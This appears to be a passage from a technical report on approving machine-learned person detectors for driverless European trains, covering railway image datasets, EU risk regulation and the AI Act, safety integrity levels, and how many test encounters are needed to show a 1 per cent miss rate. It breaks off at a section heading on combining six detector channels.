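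Zhang and colleagues warn that these models often hallucinate reasoning steps that do not match the image. To reduce this, they give the model a written log of objects and movements from a separate tracking program, which raised Qwen3-VL's score for avoiding hallucination from 72 to 81 out of 100. In one of their showcase examples, though, the model's text cites the log as confirming that several people are moving right, while the log excerpt printed with it has a person moving left. The next reasoning step has the people moving away from the camera.

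A model's stated reasons are still useful because they can be checked. If a model writes that a person is facing away, anyone can check the image, and a false statement is a warning even when the final answer is correct. CogRail's separate questions allow a similar check. A model that places a person on the track and also calls that person safe has contradicted itself, and a tester can count such cases automatically. However, a wrong answer about position does not necessarily explain a wrong answer about threat, because the model answers each question from the image without using its earlier answers.

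If a system failed to flag someone who had collapsed on the track, an assessor of SMART-RD would have only a wrong label to go on. With RailSafeNet, the assessor would first check whether there was a box around the person. A railway that used a vision-language model as CogRail does would need a detector to supply the boxes, and if the detector missed the person, the model would never be asked about them. Safety in the last two designs therefore depends on person detection, which depends on the images used to train and test it.

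### Why images of people in danger are scarce

Ordinary railway video contains very few people in danger. RailSem19 comes from about 350 hours of video, and the annotators drew boxes around only a few objects in each image, which is partly why Valach and Gruber had so few examples of people. SMART-RD, RailSafeNet, CogRail and RailVQA all use RailSem19, so good results from all four would be weaker evidence than if each used different images.

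Filming danger on purpose is difficult too. Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSDaR-AR* that any recording on a railway needs special equipment, an expensive vehicle and track that public trains normally use, and that staging obstacles or intruders is dangerous and typically not permitted. Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues (2026) give much the same reasons in *Release of the Open-Data-Set* for adding simulated scenes to a European collection of real railway images, which they describe as a prototype. Pasting people into real images, as Tian and colleagues did, is cheaper, but Nesti and colleagues argue that the pasted objects are unrealistic in size and appearance and that the method works only for single images.

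*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) surveys the public image sets and adds a new one. The following sets are the most relevant to people near the track.

| Image set | Size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | Few people and vehicles have individual labels |
| MRSI | 2,983 images with individual labels | Many near-identical images, little variety |
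| RAWPED | 22,302 images | Labels are missing for some people throughout |
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 moments, each recorded by several sensors | Only three sequences show a moving train for as long as 100 frames |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | All from one site |
| RAIL-BENCH | 2,500 images with 8,785 labelled people | Separate stills, with no labels for danger |

The missing labels in RAWPED are a serious problem for a safety test, because the test counts a false alarm when a detector finds an unlabeled person and no error when it misses one. Bätz and colleagues left RAWPED out of their comparison for this reason. OSDaR26, a successor to OSDaR23, has about ten times as many recorded moments and also includes staged scenes.

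Bätz and colleagues also found that detectors trained on everyday photographs do considerably worse on railway images than detectors trained on such images. The average precision of their best detector for people rose from 55 to 71 per cent when they trained it on RAIL-BENCH, even though its earlier training images had included many people.

### Staging danger at Görlitz

RailGoerl24 is the dataset that deals most directly with people in danger. Tagiew and colleagues recorded all of it on 24 April 2024 at a railway test centre near Görlitz in eastern Germany. They mounted a camera on a locomotive, 2.45 metres above the track, and filmed amateur actors on and around the rails. The footage consists of 61 video sequences with 33,556 boxes drawn around people. They also scanned part of the site with a laser from 40 positions on the ground, producing a three-dimensional model of the surroundings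 without moving people.

The actors included men, women, children and elderly people, and the scenes cover pregnancy and difficulty walking. Some actors wore warning jackets, and one wore a kangaroo costume. They appeared alone and in groups, in various postures, including lying on the track. Tagiew and colleagues say that earlier public datasets had no cases like a person lying on the tracks, so nobody could have used them to test whether a detector misses people who have collapsed.

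Some scenes resemble suicide attempts, even though the safety requirements for driverless trains cover only accidents. A developer could meet those requirements without testing for suicide attempts, the most common fatal situation on the tracks.

The actors agreed to appear with their faces unaltered. A network trained on images with blurred faces can learn to detect the blur instead of the person, and would then fail on a real railway, where nobody's face is blurred.

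An algorithm from EYYES, a company involved in the project, drew the initial boxes, and people checked and corrected them. This saved up to 60 per cent of the manual work. It could also hide misses, because reviewers may overlook a person who has no box, and other algorithms may miss the same person.

### What staged scenes cannot prove

The locomotive always moved away from the actors to protect them. The people in the video therefore get smaller when the train moves, whereas a person in front of an approaching train gets larger. This hardly matters for a detector that looks at one image at a time, but it does for one that uses movement. Tagiew and colleagues say the recordings are unsuitable for simulating a train travelling forwards. Playing them backwards would make the train approach, but the people would also walk backwards. RailVQA's clips come from these recordings, although its video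 questions are meant to test whether a model can anticipate danger ahead of a moving train.

A single site also makes it hard to know what a detector has learned. If a detector is trained on some sequences from Görlitz and tested on others, the same tracks and buildings appear in both, and it may do well partly because it has learned the background. Bätz and colleagues avoid this in RAIL-BENCH by taking their training and test images from different places. RailGoerl24 is therefore more useful for testing detectors trained elsewhere, but it has no night recordings, and a good result would apply only to one place on one spring day.

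The number of images also makes the set look larger than it is. Tagiew and colleagues labelled every fifteenth frame of video recorded at 25 frames a second, so neighbouring images are 0.6 seconds apart and the whole set covers about two hours. A detector that misses a person in one image will often miss the same person in the next. The 12,205 images come from 61 sequences, so the effective sample size for estimating how often a detector misses someone during an encounter is little more than 61.

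Staged scenes can show that a detector misses people lying down, but not what share of people it will miss on a real line. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of upright people and 40 per cent of those lying on the track. It misses about 4 per cent of people overall if 5 per cent of them are lying down, and about 13 per cent if 30 per cent are. The director of a staged scene chooses how many actors lie down, so the real share has to come from observations of the line.

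## What the approval rules ask of a system that learns

Suppose a railway company wants to run a driverless regional train on a European main line. A machine-learned classifier detects people in camera images of the track, and the train brakes whenever it detects someone within two metres of the rails. The company has results from staged scenes and now needs approval.

No authority will approve the detector on its own. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, who work for the French national rail safety authority, explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that an authorisation covers either a whole vehicle or a whole fixed installation. Their example is an obstacle detector that sorts the view ahead into six categories: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock and smoke. The train brakes for the four solid obstacles but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed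 for smoke. Mistaking a person for a tree is harmless because the train brakes anyway, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train speed up towards them. An assessor therefore cannot judge the detector's error rate without knowing how the train responds to each category.

### How a railway accepts a risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common safety method for changes to the railway. The company making the change, the proposer, first decides whether it is significant, considering among other things its novelty, its complexity and the worst credible result of a failure. Replacing the driver's view of the track with a neural network is clearly significant. The proposer then defines the system and its environment, identifies "all reasonably foreseeable hazards" and enters them in a hazard record. For this detector, the record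 would include missing a person, flagging one too late, and braking hard for an empty track while passengers are standing. It would also have to include missing people who are lying down, a hazard that is clearly foreseeable after the recordings at Görlitz.

The proposer can accept the risk from each hazard in one of three ways, and the assessor may not dictate which.

| Way of accepting a risk | What the proposer has to show |
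|---|---|
| Code of practice | The design follows written rules that control this hazard and that the railway industry widely recognises |
| Reference system | The system is at least as safe as a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in similar conditions |
| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated risk meets criteria based on EU or national rules |

The first two ways rely on experience, much as the British railway professionals interviewed by Hunter and colleagues do. Those who had helped to open new lines said they followed guidelines from earlier routes. The industry updates these guidelines after incidents. Hunter and colleagues point out that this backward-looking idea of safety is hard to apply to machine learning.

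Deutsche Bahn has already considered all three ways for a different learned system. Walter and Hegemann (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*, describe a robot that photographs the undersides of high-speed trains so that software can look for defects. They found rulebooks for parts of the problem but none for the whole, and no comparable system that had been in use for long, which left explicit estimation. A person detector would probably need explicit estimation too, unless the human driver can serve as its reference system.

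Walter and Hegemann also plan a "shadow experiment" in which the robot and a worker inspect the same trains over the same period. They have not settled how to count the results. If the robot misses one crack but finds another that the worker missed, it is unclear whether the crack it found makes up for the one it missed. The same problem would arise with a detector that detects people in the dark better than a driver does but misses people lying down in daylight.

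An independent assessment body checks how the proposer applied the method and what it found. The proposer usually appoints this body, which can be internal or external. Under Regulation 402/2013, the body must gain "a thorough understanding of the significant change" from the proposer's documents. It needs competence in risk management and in the affected parts of the railway, but the criteria do not mention machine learning. The national safety authority can demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk, so it may have little opportunity to correct the assessment body's mistakes, such as failing to notice that the test images contained nobody lying down.

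### One failure in ten million hours

The regulation sets two design targets for failures of technical functions. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, it may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. If it could lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷. "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail first.

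Hitting a single person on the track fits the second description. The limit is then one failure in ten million hours, or one in 2,500 years for a train that runs 4,000 hours a year. To compare a detector with this target, its miss rate has to be converted into a rate per hour:

misses per hour = encounters per hour × share of encounters missed

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the train encounters someone on the track once every 1,000 hours and the detector misses 5 per cent of these encounters. That gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, 500 times the target. To meet the target, the detector could miss at most one encounter in 10,000.

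The company does not necessarily have to achieve this. It can use a less demanding target if the failure does not lead directly to the accident and barriers outside the system, such as fences, provide the same level of safety. It can also do so if it shows that the easier target maintains the existing level of safety in that country. The second exception looks more promising for a detector, because drivers also miss people or see them too late to stop. (A country can also impose a stricter target through a national rule.)

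Any explicit estimate must be accurate enough that minor changes in its assumptions do not significantly change the resulting requirements. This is hard to meet here because nobody counts how often people are on the track. If they are there ten times as often as the company assumes, the permitted miss rate is ten times lower.

Besides meeting the numerical target, the proposer must record the conditions for safe use and control systematic failures, which the regulation defines as failures that recur under "some particular combination of inputs" or particular conditions. An error mode is almost exactly this kind of failure, so the law requires the proposer to control error modes. However, it leaves the method to "commonly acknowledged relevant standards", which deal mainly with software that people write line by line.

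### Why safety integrity levels fit learned software badly

EN 50126 is the general European standard for managing the reliability and safety of railway systems, and EN 50716, published in 2023, covers their software. Developers using these standards give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 for how dependable it has to be. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding failure rates. Level 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and each lower level allows ten times as many as the level above it. On the Copenhagen metro, speed control has level 4 and door control has level 3. The target of 10⁻⁷ is on the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

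Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, of the train manufacturer Alstom, compare these rates with the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for. Accuracy and failures per hour are different measures, so comparing them requires an encounter rate, but the example above suggests that this accuracy falls short of what the rates require. The Alstom team also says that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

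For software, an integrity level mostly determines how developers have to work. According to Walter and Hegemann, EN 50716 requires particular documents and techniques depending on the level, such as defensive programming, modular design and coding standards. The supplier must follow every mandatory requirement and justify any departure from a "highly recommended" one, and an independent assessor checks that it has done so. This approach suits software whose mistakes are in rules that people wrote. If the specification includes a rule that the train must not move with a door open, an engineer can find and check the code that implements it.

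A learned detector has no lines of code that define "person". Its answers depend on parameters set during training, so it can miss people even if the code is flawless. Boucault and colleagues trace such errors to three causes. The chosen type of model may be unable to separate people from everything else, the training images may not represent the railway line, or training may settle on parameters that are not the best available. An engineer would not find any of these problems by reading the code.

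Some of the usual measures of thorough testing are also of little use. One is code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph of an empty track can produce almost complete coverage. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems, describes this problem and recommends protective system designs, robust training methods and monitoring during operation. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) has published many guides to Regulation 402/2013, but none of the titles listed in its *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* mentions AI.

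### Stating where the detector may work

Two German specifications from 2025 fill part of the gap. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 covers terminology, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 covers the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the proposed detector, these might be daylight, no fog and speeds up to 120 km/h. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues explain that SPEC 99004 sets out the steps for defining and maintaining an ODD, and that one of its ten stated purposes is to help developers detect when a system has left its ODD. A restriction on use in fog protects people only if the train can detect fog. Boucault and colleagues ask whether the learned part can safely make that check itself.

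Testing the whole domain takes much more work than describing it. Ten conditions with four possible values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Walter and Hegemann suggest pairwise testing, in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. In this example, that takes only a few dozen tests. The justification is that many software failures result from one condition or a combination of two. But a detector might miss people only when they are lying down, in dark clothing and in shadow, and a pairwise test set may not contain that combination.

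Hunter and colleagues dislike ODDs partly because of this rapid growth in combinations. They prefer an operational domain model, which lists the hazards of a particular area, such as rain and darkness, as separate requirements. The list is shorter, but the detector must still work when it is dark and raining.

Conditions can also change after approval. Boucault and colleagues mention ageing sensors and a change in the tint of the windscreen in front of the camera, and they want operators to monitor accuracy throughout the system's life. Under Regulation 402/2013, the company can reuse an earlier acceptance on another line only if the system will work there under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions.

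### High-risk under the AI Act, but exempt from most of it

A safety component on a main-line train is "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, but that does not mean it has to meet the Act's strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications have to meet these requirements because they are high-risk.

Article 6(1) of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs third-party assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component to include any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. The proposed detector meets this definition, as would one that only warned a driver.

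Annex I of the Act lists the product laws in two sections. The directive on rail interoperability is item 17, in Section B (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). For high-risk systems in Section B products, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply under Article 2(2), plus some rules on supervised test environments once rail law has incorporated the Act's requirements. The main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, are in Articles 8 to 15 and so do not bind the company directly.

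These requirements may apply to it later through rail law. The European Commission's *Article 106* obliges EU rule-makers to take them into account when adopting rules on AI safety components under the rail directive, but it sets no deadline for adopting those rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into Section B as well, but it ordered the Commission to ensure that equivalent rules for machinery apply by 2 August 2028.

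| Part of the AI Act | Effect on the proposed detector | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 106 | New EU rail rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 60a | Countries may allow tests in real conditions | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 6(1) | The detector counts as high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 8 to 15 | No direct effect | None set for rail |

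Article 60a could be the most useful to the company. It lets a country permit tests on real lines if the country first adopts a framework, notifies the Commission and requires an agreed test plan. The tests are meant to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15, although those articles don't yet bind rail products. The company could run its detector on a train with a driver still in charge and record ordinary encounters, which staged scenes can't provide.

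A company can also adopt the requirements voluntarily. Walter and Hegemann did not know whether the Act would classify their inspection robot as high-risk, but they included its requirements for high-risk systems in their safety requirements.

### Whether to require an explanation

No EU rule currently requires the company to make its detector explainable. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it does not apply directly to rail. Regulation 402/2013 does not mention explainability, but it requires the assessment body to understand the change thoroughly, and an assessor could reasonably refuse to sign off on a detector whose errors nobody can explain.

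International standards go somewhat further. ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues read it as emphasising that people should be able to interpret AI decisions. The standard gives the company a definition and a goal, but no pass-or-fail test for its detector.

Boucault and colleagues make the clearest demand, which is that the learned part of a train be certifiable, auditable and reproducible. They ask how a developer could show that the system's output depends on "the correct characteristics of the input", and what training people need to understand an individual result. After an accident, investigators should be able to run the same version on the same recorded images and find out what failed. The detector may therefore have to stop learning before it enters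 service. But Boucault and colleagues present explanation as an open research question rather than a fixed condition of approval.

The main argument for requiring explanations is that a test covers only the situations in it. An assessor who knows that a detector relies on orange jackets can predict that it will miss a worker who has taken the jacket off, even if every worker in the test wore one.

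However, an explanation can be wrong. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who favour explainability, warn that explanations generated by methods applied after training may differ from the model's actual reasoning. They think the only safe option at present is a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a decision tree or linear regression. Railways use understandable rules for interlocking, the logic that prevents conflicting train movements, but simple models are not good at finding people in photographs. Requiring a simple model could mean missing more people in return for a better understanding of why they were missed.

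Railways also approve human drivers without explaining how their brains recognise a person. Two of Hunter and colleagues' interviewees said that drivers learn a new route by riding in the cab for weeks or months, then take an exam. The comparison with drivers is a fair argument for testing, but a limited one, because examiners can ask drivers for their reasons and have long experience of the mistakes people make. A neural network that passed the same exam might still fail in a way that no driver would.

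Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe another possibility, robustness certificates, which mathematically prove that a model's answer for a given image will stay the same if the image changes by less than a stated amount. If the guaranteed margin is too small, the train could switch to a fallback such as slowing down. The certificates help against camera noise, but they do not cover changes as large as the difference between a person standing up and a person lying down. They also do not show that the answer is correct, so a miss can be certified as robustly as a correct detection.

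In principle, enough testing could replace explanations, but it would need a very large number of independent encounters that represent the real line. With less evidence, the assessor needs some other way to look for error modes. Explanations are one option. Another is to film the same actor standing and lying down and compare the classifier's outputs, much as an assessor can alter a picture to check a vision-language model's stated reason. If the law required only explanations, a company might submit plausible pictures and nothing more. It would be more useful to require the company to show how the miss rate changes with posture, clothing, distance and light, and to let it choose the method.

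## The one per cent target and the number of tests it takes

A company needs to know what miss rate is low enough for its detector, as well as how that rate varies with posture and light. The safe.trAIn project chose a target of about 1 per cent for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. For a detector, PFD equals one minus recall, so the target allows about one missed encounter in a hundred.

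### Where the figure comes from

Zeller sums up the aim as "overall as good as driver" and bases the figure on ATO-Risk, a study for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), which published it in 2023 as report 40/2023. Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and four colleagues describe the study in *Tagungsband Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023* (edited by Oetting and Milius, 2023). The team worked out how reliable each function of a driverless train must be, using a German scoring scheme that combines the severity of an accident with the barriers that might prevent it. It then checked the results against estimates of how often an average driver makes mistakes.

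Those estimates come from two handbook methods, not from observing drivers. The team applied both methods to the same task, reacting to a clearly recognisable obstacle on open track.

The older method comes from a 1993 dissertation by Albrecht Hinzen and draws on work for the nuclear industry. The analyst decides whether a task relies on skill, rules or knowledge, how favourable the conditions are and how much stress the person is under, then looks up an error probability in a table. For this task, the probability is 2 in 1,000. The team halved it to 1 in 1,000 because Hinzen had deliberately set the values high, and overestimating how often a driver errs would justify a laxer target for the machine.

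RARA, a British railway method, starts with the error probability for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions that make mistakes more likely. The team adjusted for very little time to react, nobody checking the driver's actions, and shift work, and got between 2.9 and 8.6 errors per 1,000. RARA also covers whether the driver notices the obstacle, which Hinzen's method mostly leaves out.

For obstacles that are hard to recognise, the two methods differ by up to a factor of 100, and RARA gives error probabilities of up to one, or certain failure. "As good as a driver" could therefore mean a miss rate well below 1 per cent or far above it, depending on how many encounters involve such obstacles. The team asked only that its various methods agree to within an order of magnitude, and they did.

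safe.trAIn did not simply copy a number from ATO-Risk. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the final report of the assessors at TÜV Rheinland, explains that the scoring scheme appears only in a German draft standard and suits machine learning poorly. The project's safety experts used event trees instead. An event tree starts with a person on the track and follows what can happen next, with a probability for each branch. With invented numbers, suppose that:

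- a train encounters someone on the track once every two years
- 40 per cent of these people would not get clear unless the train braked
- a prompt flag would save half of those
- society tolerates one death from a missed person per 1,000 train-years

Missed people then die at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × PFD, or 0.1 × PFD, per train-year. To keep this rate at or below 0.001, the PFD must be at most 1 per cent. If people are on the track twice as often, the permitted PFD halves.

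In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on the project, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report that the real event trees also gave 1 per cent. They equate this with safety integrity level 2 and describe it as consistent with ATO-Risk. Siemens Mobility staff worked on both projects, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the projects were independent. Level 2 also does not come with a ready-made development method for machine learning. Röhrig points out that the railway software standard, EN 50716, marks machine learning as "not recommended" at every integrity level from 1 to 4.

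Sources also disagree about which legal route the target follows. Zeller presents it as a comparison with a reference system, the driver. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, class it as explicit risk estimation. Better data on drivers could change the target if the driver is the reference, while a count of people on the track could change it if the figure rests on an event tree.

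### Why failures are counted per encounter

Meller and colleagues chose a per-demand measure because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. Failures per hour is a good measure for equipment in constant use, such as speed control, but a detector has nobody to detect nearly all of the time.

Suppose a train runs 4,000 hours a year on a well-fenced line and encounters a person once a century. A detector that is permanently switched off would fail once in 400,000 hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is low enough for integrity level 1, even though its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 100 per cent. The hourly rate depends on both the detector and the fence, but only the detector is being assessed.

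The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about a working detector. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a separate scale for functions needed no more than once a year, on which a PFD of 1 per cent is the boundary between levels 1 and 2. A train with one encounter a year and a PFD of 1 per cent has 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. That is 25 times the EU design target of 10⁻⁷ for a failure that can directly kill one person, so the PFD would have to be 0.04 per cent to meet it. The 1 per cent target therefore depends on the exceptions in the EU regulation, such as showing that the line stays as safe as it is with drivers.

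PFD was also designed for faults that develop during use, such as an emergency valve in a chemical plant seizing up unnoticed. Engineers open and close the valve at regular intervals, and its PFD is the chance that it has seized since the last check. A detector that misses people lying down does so every day, and a weekly check with an upright dummy would never reveal it. Röhrig rejects arguments from periodic tests for this reason. A detector's PFD depends mainly on which people the train encounters, so it applies only to that detector on a particular line.

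The tests also need a definition of what counts as a demand and what counts as a success. Zeller says that the project evaluates recall on a set of scenarios and judges it against the definition of the safety function. If that function is to stop the train in time, a flag raised when a train travelling at 120 km/h is 400 metres from the person has to count as a miss.

### How many encounters a test needs

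Suppose a tester stages n independent encounters and the detector misses nobody. If its true PFD were 1 per cent, it would flag each person with probability 0.99 and all of them with probability 0.99ⁿ. The tester wants that to be at most 5 per cent, so that a detector no better than 1 per cent would rarely pass:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If a classifier handles 299 encounters without a miss, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 1 per cent. For other targets, dividing 3 by the target PFD gives roughly the number of encounters without a miss needed for the same confidence.

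If the plan allows one miss, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. A train that encounters someone every 1,000 hours would need a PFD of 1 in 10,000 to meet the hourly target. Demonstrating this PFD takes 29,956 encounters without a miss.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for a PFD below 1% | Encounters needed for a PFD below 0.01% |
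|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 773 | about 77,500 |

A hundred trains with one encounter each per year would take three years to collect 299 encounters, and 300 years to collect 30,000. The order-of-magnitude agreement that satisfied the ATO-Risk team also seems less adequate here, because a target of 10 per cent needs 29 encounters without a miss and a target of 0.1 per cent needs 2,995.

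Measured recall of 99 per cent does not prove that a detector meets the target. Ten misses in 1,000 encounters show only that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below about 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A detector must be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing the test. With a true PFD of 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss is only 22 per cent, rising to 74 per cent with a true PFD of 0.1 per cent.

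A developer whose detector fails the test may be tempted to try again. A detector with a PFD of exactly 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing on any one attempt, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten, even if every attempt uses fresh encounters. The assessor therefore needs to see the failed attempts too, and the developer has to set the number of encounters and permitted misses in advance.

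The formula also assumes that the test encounters are a random sample of encounters on the line. In Oetting and Milius's volume, Braband and his co-authors say that an AI-based function needs a database of test cases assured to be representative and complete. They cite a 2022 article by Braband and Hendrik Schäbe on AI in railway safety. No such sample of people in danger exists, and staged scenes are not random. Röhrig reports that safe.trAIn had the same problem when it tried to generalise from its measured error rate to real operation.

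### Many frames of one person are one test

Video seems to make up for the shortage of encounters, because it gives the detector several chances to spot each person. If a detector misses a person in 20 per cent of frames and its errors are independent, the probability that it misses the person in ten frames out of ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million.

But the cause of a miss in one frame, such as a dark coat against a dark embankment, is usually still there in the next. The following patterns all have a 20 per cent miss rate per frame.

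| Pattern of errors over ten frames | Share of encounters missed |
|---|---|
| Every frame has an independent 20% chance of a miss | about 1 in 10 million |
| The detector misses one person in ten in every frame, and the others in 11% of frames, independently | 10% |
| The detector misses one person in five in every frame, and never misses the others | 20% |

The per-frame figure is the same in all these cases, although one is about 100,000 times better than the target and the others are at least ten times worse. To tell them apart, an assessor needs the results grouped by encounter. Errors become less alike as the person appears larger, but by then it may be too late for the train to stop.

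The same mistake makes a test look larger than it is. If each of the 33,556 boxes that Tagiew and colleagues drew at Görlitz were an independent test, a perfect result would show a PFD below 0.009 per cent. If each of the 61 sequences counted as one test instead, the same result would show only that the PFD is below 4.8 per cent. Even that bound is too low, because the same actors and tracks recur across the sequences.

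### A good average can hide an error mode

If 1 per cent of the people in a test are lying down and the detector misses all of them but nobody else, recall is 99 per cent. This average meets the target exactly but doesn't show that the detector misses everyone who is lying down.

Even a test without a single miss may not reveal that a detector fails to recognise people lying down. If only 0.3 per cent of encounters involve someone lying down, there is a 41 per cent chance that a random sample of 299 encounters contains no such person.

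The obvious remedy is to test each kind of encounter separately. Five postures, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations. Showing a PFD below 1 per cent in each takes 60 × 299 = 17,940 encounters without a miss. At 61 sequences a day, the Görlitz team would need nearly 300 days of filming, and it cannot control when fog occurs.

Even 17,940 encounters is an underestimate. A detector with a true PFD of 0.1 per cent in every combination would miss about 18 people in that many encounters, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one combination. Allowing one miss per combination raises the total to 28,380 encounters. A detector with a PFD of exactly 1 per cent everywhere would pass in about three of the 60 combinations by luck, so a pass in one combination means little by itself.

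Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the operational design domain into very small parts, each with its own requirements and tests. This would show an assessor which conditions the developer has considered, but each division adds another set of encounters to test. *ATO application scenarios*, a project description from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), outlines work on choosing such tests for automated trains. The project runs until April 2027 and aims to produce a usable method, not a finished set of test cases.

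Finding a serious error mode takes far fewer tests than proving a low miss rate. If a detector misses half of all people lying down, testing it on five of them has a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one miss. Showing a PFD below 5 per cent takes 59 encounters without a miss, or 3,540 for all 60 combinations. A reasonable plan might combine this coarse check of every combination with a larger random sample to establish the average. The coarse check could pass a detector that misses 4 per cent of people in one combination, but it would catch one that misses everyone lying down.

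### Whether some misses should count for more

In the PFD, overlooking a group of five track workers counts as one failure, the same as overlooking one trespasser. Suppose a test has 980 encounters with one person and 20 with groups of five, and the detector misses five single people and four groups. The PFD is nine in 1,000, or 0.9 per cent, which is below the one per cent target. But the detector has missed 25 of the 1,080 people, or 2.3 per cent.

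A tester could weight each miss by the harm it causes, meaning the chance of death without a flag minus the chance of death with one. Missing someone who steps out 50 metres ahead of a fast train would get a weight close to zero, because braking would hardly have helped. The weight would be close to one for a person who has been lying in plain view for the last kilometre. A weighted total reflects what a railway cares about better than a plain count of misses does.

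The weights also give a developer more numbers to argue over, and some of them are moral judgements. ATO-Risk, for example, fully analyses the risk to children, people with disabilities and people who get onto the track by accident, such as by slipping down a slope. For trespassers and people attempting suicide, it treats the laws against entering the tracks as enough to control the risk. It recommends detecting them as well as possible, but sets no required level of reliability. In a numerical target, these two groups would have a weight of zero, although they account for most of the deaths on Europe's railways.

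Separate targets are easier to check than a weighted average. safe.trAIn has one safety objective for people on the track and another for heavy obstacles, such as fallen trees, that could injure passengers. An assessor could similarly require separate results for each group of workers, because in a weighted average, good results for some groups could hide a bad result for another.

### Whether matching the driver is enough

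German railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and the ATO-Risk team took this as its minimum. Because its assumptions are cautious, the team expects driverless trains to be somewhat safer than today's trains.

There are good reasons to ask for more than parity with a driver. Every train with the same software has the same error modes, so one weakness affects the whole fleet at once, whereas drivers make different mistakes on different days. Five hundred trains with one encounter each per year and a PFD of 1 per cent would miss five people a year. If all five were lying down, the public would be unlikely to accept that the average was as good as a driver's. A driver also does things that the target does not measure, such as sounding the horn for a child who is still on the gravel, so a system that only equals the driver at finding people on the track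 may be worse overall.

The argument for a looser target is that drivers may prevent fewer collisions than the handbook figures suggest. Thomas and Conrad call the common assumption of one error per 1,000 hours simplistic, and cite a 2024 study by Lahneche and colleagues which found that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions even in good visibility. They think such evidence could justify substantially lower safety objectives and make a technical solution more achievable, if the data are sound and the authorities and the public agree. A very strict target can also do harm if it keeps trains from running and people travel by car instead.

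The 30 per cent figure does not mean that a detector may miss the other 70 per cent of people, because in many collisions the person appears too late for any train to stop, and even a perfect detector could not prevent those. If these collisions count as demands, the driver's PFD is at least 70 per cent and no detector can come near 1 per cent. If they are excluded, the driver's PFD is how often drivers fail when there is still time to stop, which the 30 per cent figure does not measure. Any comparison between driver and detector has to use the same definition of a demand for both.

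European requirements are unsettled too. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU rail research partnership Europe's Rail, derives safety requirements for automated train operation, but the analysts did not know whether anyone had planned the work to add them to the system specification.

Requiring the detector to match a driver on average is defensible, but it should also not do much worse than a driver in any common kind of encounter. A railway could check this by showing drivers and the detector the same recorded approaches and comparing which people each flagged in time.

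## Combining several imperfect detectors

A detector that misses 4 per cent of the people on the track fails the 1 per cent target. Two such detectors together might meet it, because a person goes unnoticed only if both miss. If their misses are unrelated, that happens in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 per cent, of encounters. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this multiplication to driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, and concludes that cameras alone can be safe enough if the train has six, each with its own software.

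### From one channel to six

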